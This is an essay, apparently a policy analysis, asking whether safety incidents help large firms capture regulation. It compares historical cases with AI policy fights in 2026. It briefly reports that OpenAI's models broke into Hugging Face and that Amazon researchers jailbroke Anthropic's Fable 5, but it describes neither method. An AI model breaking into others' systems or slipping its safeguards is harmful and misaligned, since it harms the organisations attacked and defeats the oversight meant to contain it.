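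The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers had wanted inspection all along, contrary to the familiar story in which Sinclair and Roosevelt beat them. Several European countries had banned American pork around 1880 and lifted the bans only after Congress passed an inspection law in 1891. By 1904 federal inspectors examined 73% of the largest packers' animals but missed many of their smaller competitors' animals. Large packers lost money whenever an inspector condemned a sick cow, while small packers could buy condemned animals cheaply and sell the meat.

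The meatpackers' spokesman, Thomas Wilson, told a House committee in June 1906 that they "have always been in favor of the extension of the inspection". But they objected to paying for the inspectors and printing the canning date on tins, as Beveridge's bill required. Congress dropped both requirements and gave the inspectors $3 million a year of public money, when their budget had never exceeded $800,000. George Perkins wrote to the banker J. P. Morgan that the law would "practically give them a government certificate for their goods".

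The economist Patrick Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, agrees that the packers gained but thinks Kolko misdescribes how. He argues that they never set out to get a new law in 1906, but rewrote a hostile one that reformers and politicians threatened them with. One of their allies in the House, William Lorimer, promised that his committee would never approve Beveridge's bill. Wilson did ask Congress to extend inspection to small firms, which he said had "a tremendous advantage" because they lost nothing to condemnations. Newman and Kolko use much of the same evidence but disagree about whether a company that turns a threatening bill to its advantage has sought regulation. The same question arises over OpenAI's endorsement of California bills that it had earlier declined to support.

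Critics have also questioned Kolko's reliability. According to an Econlib essay that disputes much of the praise for him, libertarians admired Kolko for nearly fifty years, although he was a socialist, because he seemed to show that big business had wanted regulation. Bradley and Donway, two writers sympathetic to free markets, accuse him of reversing the meaning of a quotation about trusts (large business combinations) by leaving out part of it. That quotation was not about meat, and Wilson's testimony comes from a public hearing whose record anyone can read.

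Small producers had also wanted inspection, as long as it targeted the Chicago packers. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that inspectors see animals alive before slaughter, which would have shut out beef that the Chicago packers had slaughtered and then shipped in refrigerated railway cars. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces the federal law of 1891 partly to complaints from local slaughterhouses that were losing customers to this cheaper beef. This weakens the view that inspection was the big packers' idea, but it concerns the earlier law and leaves Kolko's account of 1906 mostly untouched. Lauck (1998), in *Competition in the Grain Belt Meatpacking Sector after World War II*, points out that Libecap nonetheless doubts the small firms' arguments and thinks they lost out to a more efficient way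 of selling beef.

There is more evidence of what small packers complained about after the 1906 law than of what they asked for before it. The law required inspection of all meat sold across state lines or abroad, and let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary standards for the plants. It exempted farmers who slaughtered their own animals and retail butchers who supplied their own customers. In September a trade paper, the *National Provisioner*, warned that the department could ruin a small packer just by deciding that the business wasn't worth an inspector's salary. Others objected to the cost of rebuilding their plants. The big packers had largely rebuilt theirs already.

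The evidence on competition is confusing. Newman, citing the trade press, writes that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. But official figures in Farrington's *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection* (1908) show that plants under inspection rose from 163 to 708 in the law's first year. Both could be right, since one company may own several plants, and a plant already trading across state lines could enter the official count without being new. Kolko reports that the number of companies in the industry grew by 52% between 1899 and 1909. If the number of interstate packers really fell by two-thirds after 1906, many packers probably stopped selling across state lines and carried on locally.

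Butchers outside the federal inspection system had plenty of local business. Farrington, the assistant chief of the bureau that ran the inspections, estimated that they slaughtered almost 5 million cattle in 1907, while inspected plants slaughtered 7.6 million. The uninspected butchers therefore killed about 39% of the two groups' combined total.

The big packers seem to have done well for a while. Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth in 1906 to more than 9% in 1910, and the Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919. The First World War accounts for some of that, because European governments bought large quantities of meat. By 1929 the share had fallen to 58%. Refrigerated trucks had begun to move slaughtering away from Chicago, and after the Second World War most of the old leaders failed or were sold to other companies.

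Newman thinks consumers lost. He cites an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents to a pound of meat, about a quarter of its price, and argues that thorough cooking would have made much of the condemned meat safe. But the packers had an obvious reason to blame inspection for high prices. Conditions were also poor in slaughterhouses without federal inspectors. Of the 327 that Indiana's board of health visited, only 23 met the state's sanitary standards. A butcher at one uninspected plant said people brought their animals there because federal inspectors would condemn the sick ones.

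Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”*, found that tuberculosis in cattle was a serious and growing danger to people around 1900, and that real concern about health motivated the rules against it. So the public probably gained from inspection but paid too much for it, which looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. Beveridge would have made the packers pay for inspection.

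Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drugs Act on the same day. Earlier versions had failed for years, partly because rival producers opposed each other. Makers of two kinds of baking powder each wanted a law that disadvantaged the other, and distillers of straight whiskey were fighting makers of blended whiskey. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) compares a 1903 Senate vote on whether to consider a similar bill with the 1906 vote on the act itself. The share of senators they record as voting yes rose from 32% to 71%. Law and Libecap credit *The Jungle* and a magazine series on quack medicines with breaking the deadlock. They also found that the groups behind the law gained less than they had expected, because they couldn't control the courts or the agency that enforced it.

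### Drug approval, 1962

Around 1960, thousands of women in Europe and elsewhere who took the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy had babies with severely deformed limbs. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a 1938 safety law to hold up its application. News that the country had narrowly avoided the same disaster caused an uproar in the summer of 1962, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that October.

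Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating large drug companies since 1959, mostly over high prices, and wanted to make them license their patents to competitors after a few years. The companies had not asked for stricter testing, but their trade association was more willing to bargain over it than over the patent proposal, which it fought hard. Smaller firms that copied existing drugs stood to gain from Kefauver's original bill, which would have let them make patented medicines and reassured doctors about cheap ones. The final law left out compulsory licensing, so the large companies avoided the part they hated most but accepted much stricter testing.

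Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set time. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to approve the drug first, and the company had to show with well-controlled studies that it was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide was a safety problem, and the FDA had kept it off the US market under the old law. Congress used the scare to pass a rule about effectiveness, much as supporters of the July 2026 House bills later used the Hugging Face break-in.

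*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared the number of new drugs introduced before and after the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. New combinations and versions of existing drugs fell from 298 a year to 94. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, and concluded that the law explained essentially the whole drop. He then estimated what patients lost by not having the missing drugs and subtracted the money they no longer wasted on useless ones. He estimated that, on balance, the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on all their medicines.

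His prediction from past trends can't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed around 1962. Chemists may have already found many of the easier drugs, and companies may have become more careful after thalidomide even without the law. Economists tried to allow for this by comparing the United States with Britain, whose regulators demanded less proof at the time. British companies also got fewer new drugs for their research money in the 1960s, but the American decline was considerably steeper, so the law and something else probably both contributed to the American decline.

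The missing drugs are also hard to value. Peltzman inferred their value from what people bought, but patients mostly take what doctors prescribe, and a doctor may need years to find out that a drug is useless. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins criticized his paper in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), published in the same journal. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of them ineffective, which gives some idea of how common useless drugs were.

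The best evidence that large firms gained comes from Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), which compared American drug companies of different sizes, using British ones as a control. After the rules tightened, the smaller American companies became far less productive at research. The largest suffered much less, and their sales gains more than made up for the loss because they had fewer new drugs to compete with. Grabowski and Vernon had already found, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, that innovation was becoming concentrated in large multinational firms, and that regulation was a major reason research had become riskier and more expensive.

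The drug companies spent three years resisting Kefauver, and the biggest of them still gained from the law, which is the opposite of what Sacks suspects of Anthropic. Someone who saw only the results might have accused them of writing the law, even though their lobbying alone would have suggested that it would hurt them.

Whether the public lost is still disputed. Peltzman's count of new drugs is reliable, but his estimate of their value is much less so, and it gives little weight to the possibility of another drug like thalidomide getting past the 1938 law.

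### Lead in toys, 2008

In the summer of 2007 Mattel recalled well over a million toys because its Chinese suppliers had used lead paint, and other companies recalled many more. Lead can permanently damage a child's brain. Congress responded by passing the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, with only four votes against it across both houses. President George W. Bush signed it in August 2008.

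The Toy Industry Association, whose members include Mattel and Hasbro, called for mandatory testing in the autumn of 2007. Parents had stopped trusting toys, and a federal requirement would help to win them back. The large companies already tested their toys and wanted one national standard instead of several state ones. Small toymakers hardly took part in the debate. Many learned what the law required only after it passed, and a group of them then formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to ask for exemptions and cheaper ways to test.

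The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 sharply lowered the amount of lead allowed in products for children aged 12 and under, and required manufacturers to have them tested by an accredited independent laboratory. A company could use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission was satisfied that it protected children at least as well and that managers couldn't put pressure on the testers. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Any company could apply, but small toymakers rarely had laboratories of their own. Mattel, whose recalls had done most to bring about the law, could now do its own testing, while small competitors with clean records had to pay outside laboratories.

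If an outside laboratory charges $500 to test one kind of toy, the fee adds a twentieth of a cent to the cost of each toy for a company that makes a million, and $10 for a craftsman who makes 50. A toymaker with thirty designs would have to pay the fee thirty times, and again whenever the materials changed.

The commission postponed much of the testing requirement for all firms, so the law hurt small toymakers less than they had feared. Some still left the US market, including Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys. In August 2011 Congress passed a relief law, with two votes against it in the House. It required the commission to find cheaper tests for small-batch manufacturers or exempt them from some of the independent testing. To qualify, a company could earn no more than $1 million a year from consumer products and make no more than 7,500 units of the toy in question. Every company still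 had to meet the lead limits and get independent tests for lead paint, cribs and pacifiers. The relief law also exempted ordinary books and most second-hand goods, which the original law had covered with little reason.

Large toymakers clearly wanted mandatory testing, and Mattel got a cheaper way to comply. Their overall gain is hard to show because there are no good before-and-after figures on market share and the recession hit toy sales at the same time. Children were probably safer. The commission counted 172 toy recalls in fiscal 2008 and 34 in 2011, although recalls also depend on how hard officials look. The main harm to small firms came from a drafting mistake that Congress took three years to fix.

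### Oil-spill liability, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and BP's well leaked for 87 days. Under a 1990 law, the company responsible for an offshore spill had to pay for the whole clean-up but no more than $75 million for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income. The cap didn't apply to gross negligence or to breaches of federal safety rules. BP said it would pay all legitimate claims, even above the cap.

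Several Democratic senators, led by Robert Menendez, proposed raising the cap to $10 billion, and later removing it. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents the oil majors, also opposed the change. By the critics' theory, the majors should have welcomed it, because they could survive paying that much and most independents (smaller companies that only explore and produce) couldn't.

The independents argued that insurers offered far less than $10 billion of cover, so only companies large enough to pay that much themselves could keep drilling. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska made the same argument when she blocked the bill in May. She was in effect warning that a law written to punish BP would leave drilling in the Gulf to companies like BP. In July the House voted 209 to 193 to remove the cap, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2014 officials raised the cap to about $134 million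 to account for inflation.

Small firms therefore gained, but it isn't clear that the public did. If an independent driller with few assets causes a large spill without gross negligence or a breach of the rules, its victims must rely on a federal fund, which is also capped, or bear the loss themselves. A low liability cap keeps small drillers in business partly by shifting the risk of a catastrophe to other people. Erickson prefers liability to audits, but in this case small firms said full liability would put them out of business.

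After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Interior Department required companies to show that they could get equipment to cap a runaway well before it would issue a deepwater drilling permit. Four major oil companies set up a billion-dollar venture to build such equipment. Smaller independent companies formed their own group around equipment that the contractor Helix had used during the spill. One of these independents, Noble Energy, received the first permit for a new deepwater well after the disaster, in February 2011. The smaller companies could keep drilling in deep water under a demanding safety rule because they could share the cost of meeting it.

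### Food safety, 2011

A series of outbreaks and recalls, rather than a single disaster, led to the Food Safety Modernization Act. Contaminated spinach sickened about 200 people in 2006. Salmonella from one peanut company sickened more than 700 people and killed nine in 2008 and 2009. In 2010 two Iowa egg producers recalled half a billion eggs. President Barack Obama signed the act in January 2011.

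Big food manufacturers and the main produce associations supported a stronger law. An outbreak at one farm can stop people from buying any spinach, so careful growers lose money because of careless ones. California's leafy-greens growers had also adopted a strict private code after 2006. A federal law would make their competitors meet similar standards, which is close to what the Chicago packers wanted a century earlier.

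Small farmers wanted an exemption. Senators Jon Tester, who farms in Montana, and Kay Hagan of North Carolina wrote an amendment for them. It exempts a farm from the main produce standards if it sells less than $500,000 of food a year and more than half of those sales are directly to consumers, or to shops and restaurants in the same state or within 275 miles. The FDA can withdraw the exemption from a farm that it links to an outbreak.

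About twenty produce associations objected to Tester's amendment exempting small farms, and some dropped their support for the bill. They said that bacteria can contaminate food from a farm of any size. That is hard to dispute, but the argument would also serve anyone who wanted small competitors to bear the same costs. Tester's side replied that a farm selling lettuce at a local market can make only so many people ill, and that its customers know whom to hold responsible. Congress kept the amendment, so the large firms that had sought the law failed to get it applied to their small competitors.

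Among the farms it covers, the law burdens small ones much more. John Bovay, Peyton Ferrier and Chen Zhen, in a 2018 report for the Department of Agriculture, estimated that compliance would cost the smallest covered farms about 7% of their sales and the largest about 0.3%. Small farms that sell through wholesalers have the most to worry about, because they don't qualify for Tester and Hagan's exemption. These figures are forecasts of cost, and nobody has convincingly separated the law's effect on the number of farms from the long decline already under way.

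It is just as hard to say what consumers gained. Official surveillance hasn't shown a clear overall fall in the main foodborne infections since 2011, but laboratories now use tests that find cases they would once have missed. The produce standards also took effect gradually, years after the act.

### What the cases share

| Case | Did large firms seek the rule? | Did they gain? | Was the public worse off? |
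|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, 1906 | They wanted wider inspection, but fought the bill until Congress changed it | Yes, for a decade or more | Probably not, though taxpayers paid |
| Drugs, 1962 | No | The largest did | Disputed |
| Toys, 2008 | Yes, mandatory testing | Mattel got a cheaper way to comply; the rest is unclear | Probably not |
| Oil liability, 2010 | No, and it failed | No rule to gain from | Possibly, because the bill failed |
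| Food, 2011 | Yes, but without the small-farm exemption | Unclear | No good evidence that it was |

We cannot confidently answer yes to all three questions for any of the five cases. The meat case comes closest, but answering yes there requires believing the packers about prices and discounting what Indiana's inspectors saw. The drug case has the strongest evidence that large firms gained and the weakest evidence that they asked for the rule. Lobbying is a poor guide to who profits, which is a problem for people who judge AI bills by whether Anthropic supports them.

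Large firms had more success influencing the terms of a law than whether it passed. The packers avoided paying for inspectors, the drug companies kept their patents, and Mattel could keep testing toys in its own laboratories. Each outcome depended on a clause that most voters would never have heard of. These cases support Yandle's advice to look at the details.

Small firms also gained, as Stigler would have expected. Retail butchers, small farms and independent drillers got what they needed at the time, and small toymakers got it three years late. These firms were numerous and well liked, which helped because a senator who votes against woodcarvers or family farms will hear complaints from constituents.

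### How AI differs

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the retail butcher, because only a handful of companies train the models. Many of the competitors that a rule might keep out don't exist yet, so they can't testify to Congress.

The small-firm exemptions for farms and toys also rest on the assumption that a small producer can do only a small amount of harm. That may not be true of AI, because a small company's model might help someone poison a city. AI resembles offshore drilling, where a company of modest size can cause an enormous spill. The exemption for drilling kept small firms in business but left the public to bear the risk.

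Uninspected meat was easier to keep out of a market than foreign AI models are. It had to travel by rail or ship, where an official could stop it, but anyone can download a Chinese model's weights in an afternoon. An American AI law might therefore do less to protect OpenAI from foreign rivals than the 1906 Meat Inspection Act did to protect Armour from small packers, and it might also do less to protect the public. The packers could also use their federal inspection stamp to win back customers in Europe. American AI companies might like a similar stamp, but so far foreign governments seem more worried than reassured by Washington's control over the models.

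Leaders also change places faster in AI. Armour and Swift stayed near the top of their industry for half a century, whereas a lead in AI may last only a few months. A rule that takes three years to come into force may protect a company other than the one that lobbied for it. But if AI systems start to do most AI research, even a short lead could grow quickly, and a short delay for rivals might be worth more than the packers' decade of extra profit.

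All of these comparisons rest on cases that people remember because they make a good story. Kolko's account of the meatpackers became famous because readers were surprised that the villains had wanted the law. Few people would write a book about a safety rule that cost large firms money, saved some lives and left the market as it was. To find out how often incumbents gain, a researcher would have to start from a list of disasters, including the many after which Congress did nothing, and track what happened to firms of every size.

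## Whether an incident raises or lowers companies' influence

In 1906, meatpackers couldn't stop an inspection law once the public was angry, but they got much of it rewritten, so it is hard to say whether the scandal weakened or strengthened them. Thierer and other critics of AI regulation expect a scare to strengthen large companies, because frightened legislators hurry and have to ask the industry how its technology works.

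The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) predicts the opposite. His main finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience is the importance that voters attach to an issue. Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which few voters care about. Politicians gain little by learning about such a subject and even less by fighting managers over it, so the managers usually get their way. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) adds that companies benefit when politicians hand a question to experts, many of whom work for those companies. This gets harder when the public is paying attention and distrusts experts.

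Thierer thinks expertise is most useful to a company during a panic, while Culpepper thinks it is most useful when the public is paying little attention. Evidence from takeover rules can't show who is right, because the public rarely panics about takeovers. Financial regulation after the 2008 crash is a better test, since voters were furious and the subject was just as difficult.

### Hedge funds in Europe

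In *Lobbying under Pressure*, Woll (2013) used documents and about a dozen interviews to study how the European Union came to regulate hedge funds, which invest for institutions and the wealthy, often with borrowed money. Before the financial crisis, the responsible commissioner, Charlie McCreevy, repeatedly said that the EU would not regulate them. But in 2009 the Commission's president needed French and German support for a second term, and both governments wanted progress on a hedge fund law. The Commission proposed one that April.

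Fund managers asked politicians they knew to exempt them from the law, but failed. One lobbyist compared the managers to "frightened sparrows trying to stop a steam-roller". British Treasury meetings were so crowded that people worth hundreds of millions sat on the floor, and some shouted at officials who told them the law was coming.

So far Culpepper is right, but one part of the financial industry, France's ordinary mutual funds, did rather well at first. They had been under European rules since 1985 and had begun to compete with hedge funds, so they wanted hedge funds to bear the same costs. Above all they opposed a "passport" that would let funds based outside the EU sell throughout it. French banks and private equity firms did not share this objection. The French government sided with the mutual funds anyway, because their demand suited President Nicolas Sarkozy's campaign against unregulated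 finance and his alliance with Germany. Woll concludes that public attention made the government's own strategy more important, and that this strategy determined which lobby it listened to. Her account of the French decision relies partly on anonymous lobbyists, but a French official also told her he was puzzled that his government wasn't defending most of its investment industry.

The mutual funds also benefited from the Commission's haste, because officials saved time by copying much of their draft from existing directives, including the one for mutual funds. An established company can therefore gain from a rushed law without lobbying for it, if the rules it already follows are the easiest to copy. Lehane's voluntary standards could help OpenAI in the same way.

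The hedge funds regained some influence during the 18 months of negotiation that followed. The private equity association withdrew a statement opposing the whole proposal and endorsed European rules so that it could influence the details. The member of the European Parliament in charge of the text held 198 meetings with industry representatives. Governments removed a proposed cap on borrowing and loosened other provisions. The mutual funds wanted a ban on outside funds but got only a delay until 2015.

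### Meetings about the Volcker rule

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 to prevent another financial crisis. One section, the Volcker rule, restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds, but Congress left regulators to write many of the definitions. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Krawiec examined five federal agencies' meeting logs for the period from the day President Obama signed the law until the regulators proposed a detailed rule in October 2011.

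| Who met the agencies | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 |
| Law firms representing them | 35 |
| Their trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 |
| Unions, public interest and research groups | 19 |
| Others: the rule's two Senate sponsors, Paul Volcker and their staff | 12 |

The industry accounted for 93.1% of the meetings. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, while everyone who might have argued against the banks had 31 combined.

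The public sent most of the roughly 8,000 comment letters that the regulators received, but 7,316 were almost identical copies of a form letter. Another 515 people wrote in their own words, mostly to say how angry they were. One of them, quoted in Krawiec's title, accused the banks of trying to "screw joe the plummer". Almost none of the public's letters explained how to define the trading that the law restricted, which was what the regulators had to decide, whereas the banks and their lawyers explained it at length.

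These counts are less exact than they look. Krawiec counted each organisation at a meeting separately, so four unions that met the Securities and Exchange Commission together counted as four meetings, and a single meeting with 27 financial institutions in April 2011 counted as 27. She also measured attempts to influence the rule, not success. And a bank that must change its business naturally has more questions than a union does.

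Krawiec's finding about hedge funds may matter more for AI. Hedge funds asked for a lenient rule because banks invested in them, even though the funds also competed with banks' trading desks and might have gained from a strict rule. Regulators therefore heard much the same advice from banks and hedge funds.

### Losing on whether to regulate, recovering in the details

Both predictions could be right about different stages of making a rule. When the public is angry, companies find it hard to prevent regulation altogether, as Culpepper expects. But officials must then write hundreds of pages of definitions and exceptions. Few voters follow that work, and officials again need the industry's knowledge to do it.

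*Financial industry groups' adaptation to the post‐crisis regulatory environment* (Young, 2013) found this sort of shift among global banks and derivatives dealers. Public attention had weakened their ability to veto proposals, so they put more effort into the stages before and after the main decision. They regulated themselves, hoping to influence what governments would consider, and lobbied more about when new rules would start than about what the rules said. Asking for delay is shrewd because a company can do it without appearing to oppose safety.

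Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a longer cycle in which an angry majority passes a law after a crash, the public loses interest, and the industry quietly gets the law weakened. For example, Dodd-Frank required regulators to limit bonuses that rewarded reckless lending, but eight years later they had drafted rules and adopted none. Coffee thinks small, well-organised groups usually outlast a large public whose members each have little at stake.

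Not all of his examples favour the biggest companies. Later revisions can remove the advantages a law gives them, as well as its safety protections. Dodd-Frank put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under especially close supervision, and Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion, which freed medium-sized banks but not the largest ones. Similarly, a 2002 accounting law led to audits that cost small companies too much, and Congress and regulators soon relaxed the requirement for them.

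The industry doesn't always win the details either. *From outsiders to insiders* (Kastner, 2017) found that industry groups had less influence than one might have expected on European rules for mortgages and retail investments after the crisis, and that newly mobilised groups got some of their main demands into the rules. Coffee also found that Europe, unlike the United States, had not begun to dismantle its reforms, perhaps because no single party can take over the EU and no lobby can win by persuading one leader. American AI companies can win that way, as when Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had to persuade only Trump.

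### What the AI companies asked for

An important difference between AI and banking is that several leading AI companies say they want a law. The banks that Krawiec counted mostly wanted confirmation that the new rule wouldn't stop what they were doing. The table compares what five AI companies sought before and after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

| Company | Before April 2026 | After | What it got |
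|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing (2023), then the defeat of SB 1047 (2024) | Mandatory federal rules, audits, four California bills | California laws on auditors and assessors; no federal law; a delayed model |
| Anthropic | Transparency laws; lukewarm support for an amended SB 1047 | An agency able to block models; action on chips and distillation | No agency; two models offline for about two weeks; a tighter chip rule |
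| Google DeepMind | Google opposed SB 1047 | An industry-funded testing body under federal supervision | A White House review of a similar idea, but no law |
| Meta | The defeat of SB 1047 | No 90-day testing period; no limits on open weights | Voluntary testing of up to 30 days; no ban on open models as of October |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | The same, and no limits on open weights | No ban on open models as of October; a tighter chip rule |

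OpenAI's position changed the most. When Altman recommended licensing to the Senate in May 2023, no licensing bill was close to passing. A year later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which the California legislature passed. In June 2026, after Mythos but before the Hugging Face break-in, the company published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argued that decisions about frontier AI should go through democratic processes. It proposed compulsory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department.

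The Institute for Security and Technology noticed that under this plan a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. CAISI would probably miss it often. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the office has a budget of $15 million and would need $84 million a year to do its work under Trump's AI plan. The deadline could therefore decide whether anyone tests the model at all. A company can use details like this to win back what it concedes in a plan's most publicized terms.

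On 21 July, the day it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic had endorsed a stronger version weeks earlier. That version required independent tests every six months and public reports on the results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. The version OpenAI endorsed had none of these provisions, according to Axios.

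Seven weeks later, OpenAI's public position had changed. Lehane wrote on 9 September that the company supported independent audits in Massachusetts and had reconsidered some of the California bills because of "the recent jump in capabilities". On 15 September he told lawmakers that OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work.

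Lehane gives the models' new abilities as the reason, and the models had become much more capable. But a company whose models have just broken into another organisation's systems would also struggle to argue against regulation. OpenAI may have supported regulation so that it could help write it, as Europe's private equity association did. Its endorsements alone don't show whether it changed its mind or only its tactics, and neither does what is known of its lobbying that month. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

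Whatever its reasons, OpenAI accepted stricter rules after the break-in than it had accepted that morning in July. Culpepper would predict this, and it is hard to explain if an incident simply strengthens the company that caused it.

### Business models and positions

A company's business predicts its position on open weights and chips fairly well, but predicts its position on safety rules much less well. OpenAI mostly sold access to closed models throughout this period, yet it went from proposing licences to fighting SB 1047 to supporting audits. Anthropic has nearly the same business and usually asked for more regulation. Google opposed SB 1047, but Hassabis later proposed tests that would become compulsory.

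The political situation may better predict a company's position on regulation, at least for OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 when it might have become law and returned to supporting regulation when opposition would have been embarrassing. By September OpenAI was endorsing state bills as well, which weakens the defense that it had always preferred federal rules to state ones, though Lehane still says it prefers federal rules for independent assessments.

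### What Congress and the White House did

Public attention did not produce a federal law. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The delay suited Andreessen, Sacks and the other opponents of heavy rules better than it suited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had asked for legislation.

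The bills became tougher over the year. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. One, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let officials limit how fast models improve. This trend fits Culpepper's theory well. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. The sponsors may have thought a new regulator would need time to hire people, but the public could easily lose interest before the measures start, and companies could use the time to seek exemptions.

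An incident can also weaken a company because outsiders can find out what happened, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI came forward. On 10 August several members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to demand more information. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* reports that Hugging Face's policy manager, Ian Reynolds, then argued for standard disclosure requirements at a Washington event. Like the groups Kastner studied, Hugging Face, which is not a frontier laboratory, received attention that it might not otherwise have had.

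Trump's June order is the clearest AI example of companies and investors failing to prevent government action but getting weaker terms. For several days, Sacks, Musk and others appeared to have blocked the order, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, but Trump then signed the weaker version.

The leading developers then got a part in writing the details. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order told federal agencies to design the testing framework with AI developers. Krawiec could count the banks' meetings because agencies had chosen to publish their logs. But according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating companies could read this framework, so outsiders couldn't compare drafts to see how far the AI companies had softened it.

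### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

It is also possible that the incidents of 2026 gave power mainly to the government. The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence for this, although a company prompted it.

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent directly, and he did so the same day (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to deal with the problem and he refused. Anthropic's officials argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but they did not persuade anyone in time. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights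 AI power struggle* says the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

Amazon develops AI models of its own, so one could suspect it of using the government against a competitor. There are good reasons to doubt this:

- Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, as the Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* points out, so damage to Anthropic would also cost Amazon money.
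- Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other laboratories.
- Five other companies reportedly helped to trigger the government's action, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.
- Officials chose the remedy, and Trump approved it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

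The remedy may have had as much to do with politics as with security. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had used a technique that defenders use and that the government's response was wildly disproportionate. The Decoder also cites a source who said officials were annoyed by Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" over the release. Anthropic picked Moussouris, and the other source is anonymous, so neither account is conclusive.

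### Government control over new models

When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Altman announced it on social media as "bad news". In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted models, which the companies had previously chosen themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government had in practice begun to license models.

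The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump, but Sacks also objected to these restrictions. They applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that critics accuse of controlling AI policy. If these companies had captured the government, they would probably not have needed its permission to let customers use their products.

This gives developers another reason to want a statute like the FRONTIER Act, which limits emergency orders. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* found that investors and executives also wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions, and quoted a venture capitalist who called the government's new role "hugely bearish". OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests for binding rules that summer may therefore have been partly meant to protect them from the White House, whatever effect the rules would have on startups. This motive can't explain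 Amodei's June plan, which he published two days before the directive.

The government's power is limited because it knows much less about AI than the companies do. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. Officials accepted Anthropic's help even to grade jailbreaks. They could withdraw a model in an evening, but they needed its developer and that developer's rivals to tell them how dangerous it was. Thierer's argument about expertise therefore applies even when the government is plainly in charge.

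When officials can act at their own discretion, companies that can reach the right official also have an advantage. Jassy spoke to the Treasury Secretary within a day, while the founder of a small security firm with the same evidence might have waited weeks for a reply. Voters were already alarmed about AI, but they couldn't have responded to a phone call they didn't know about. In this respect the directive resembles Culpepper's quiet politics, although the subject was front-page news.

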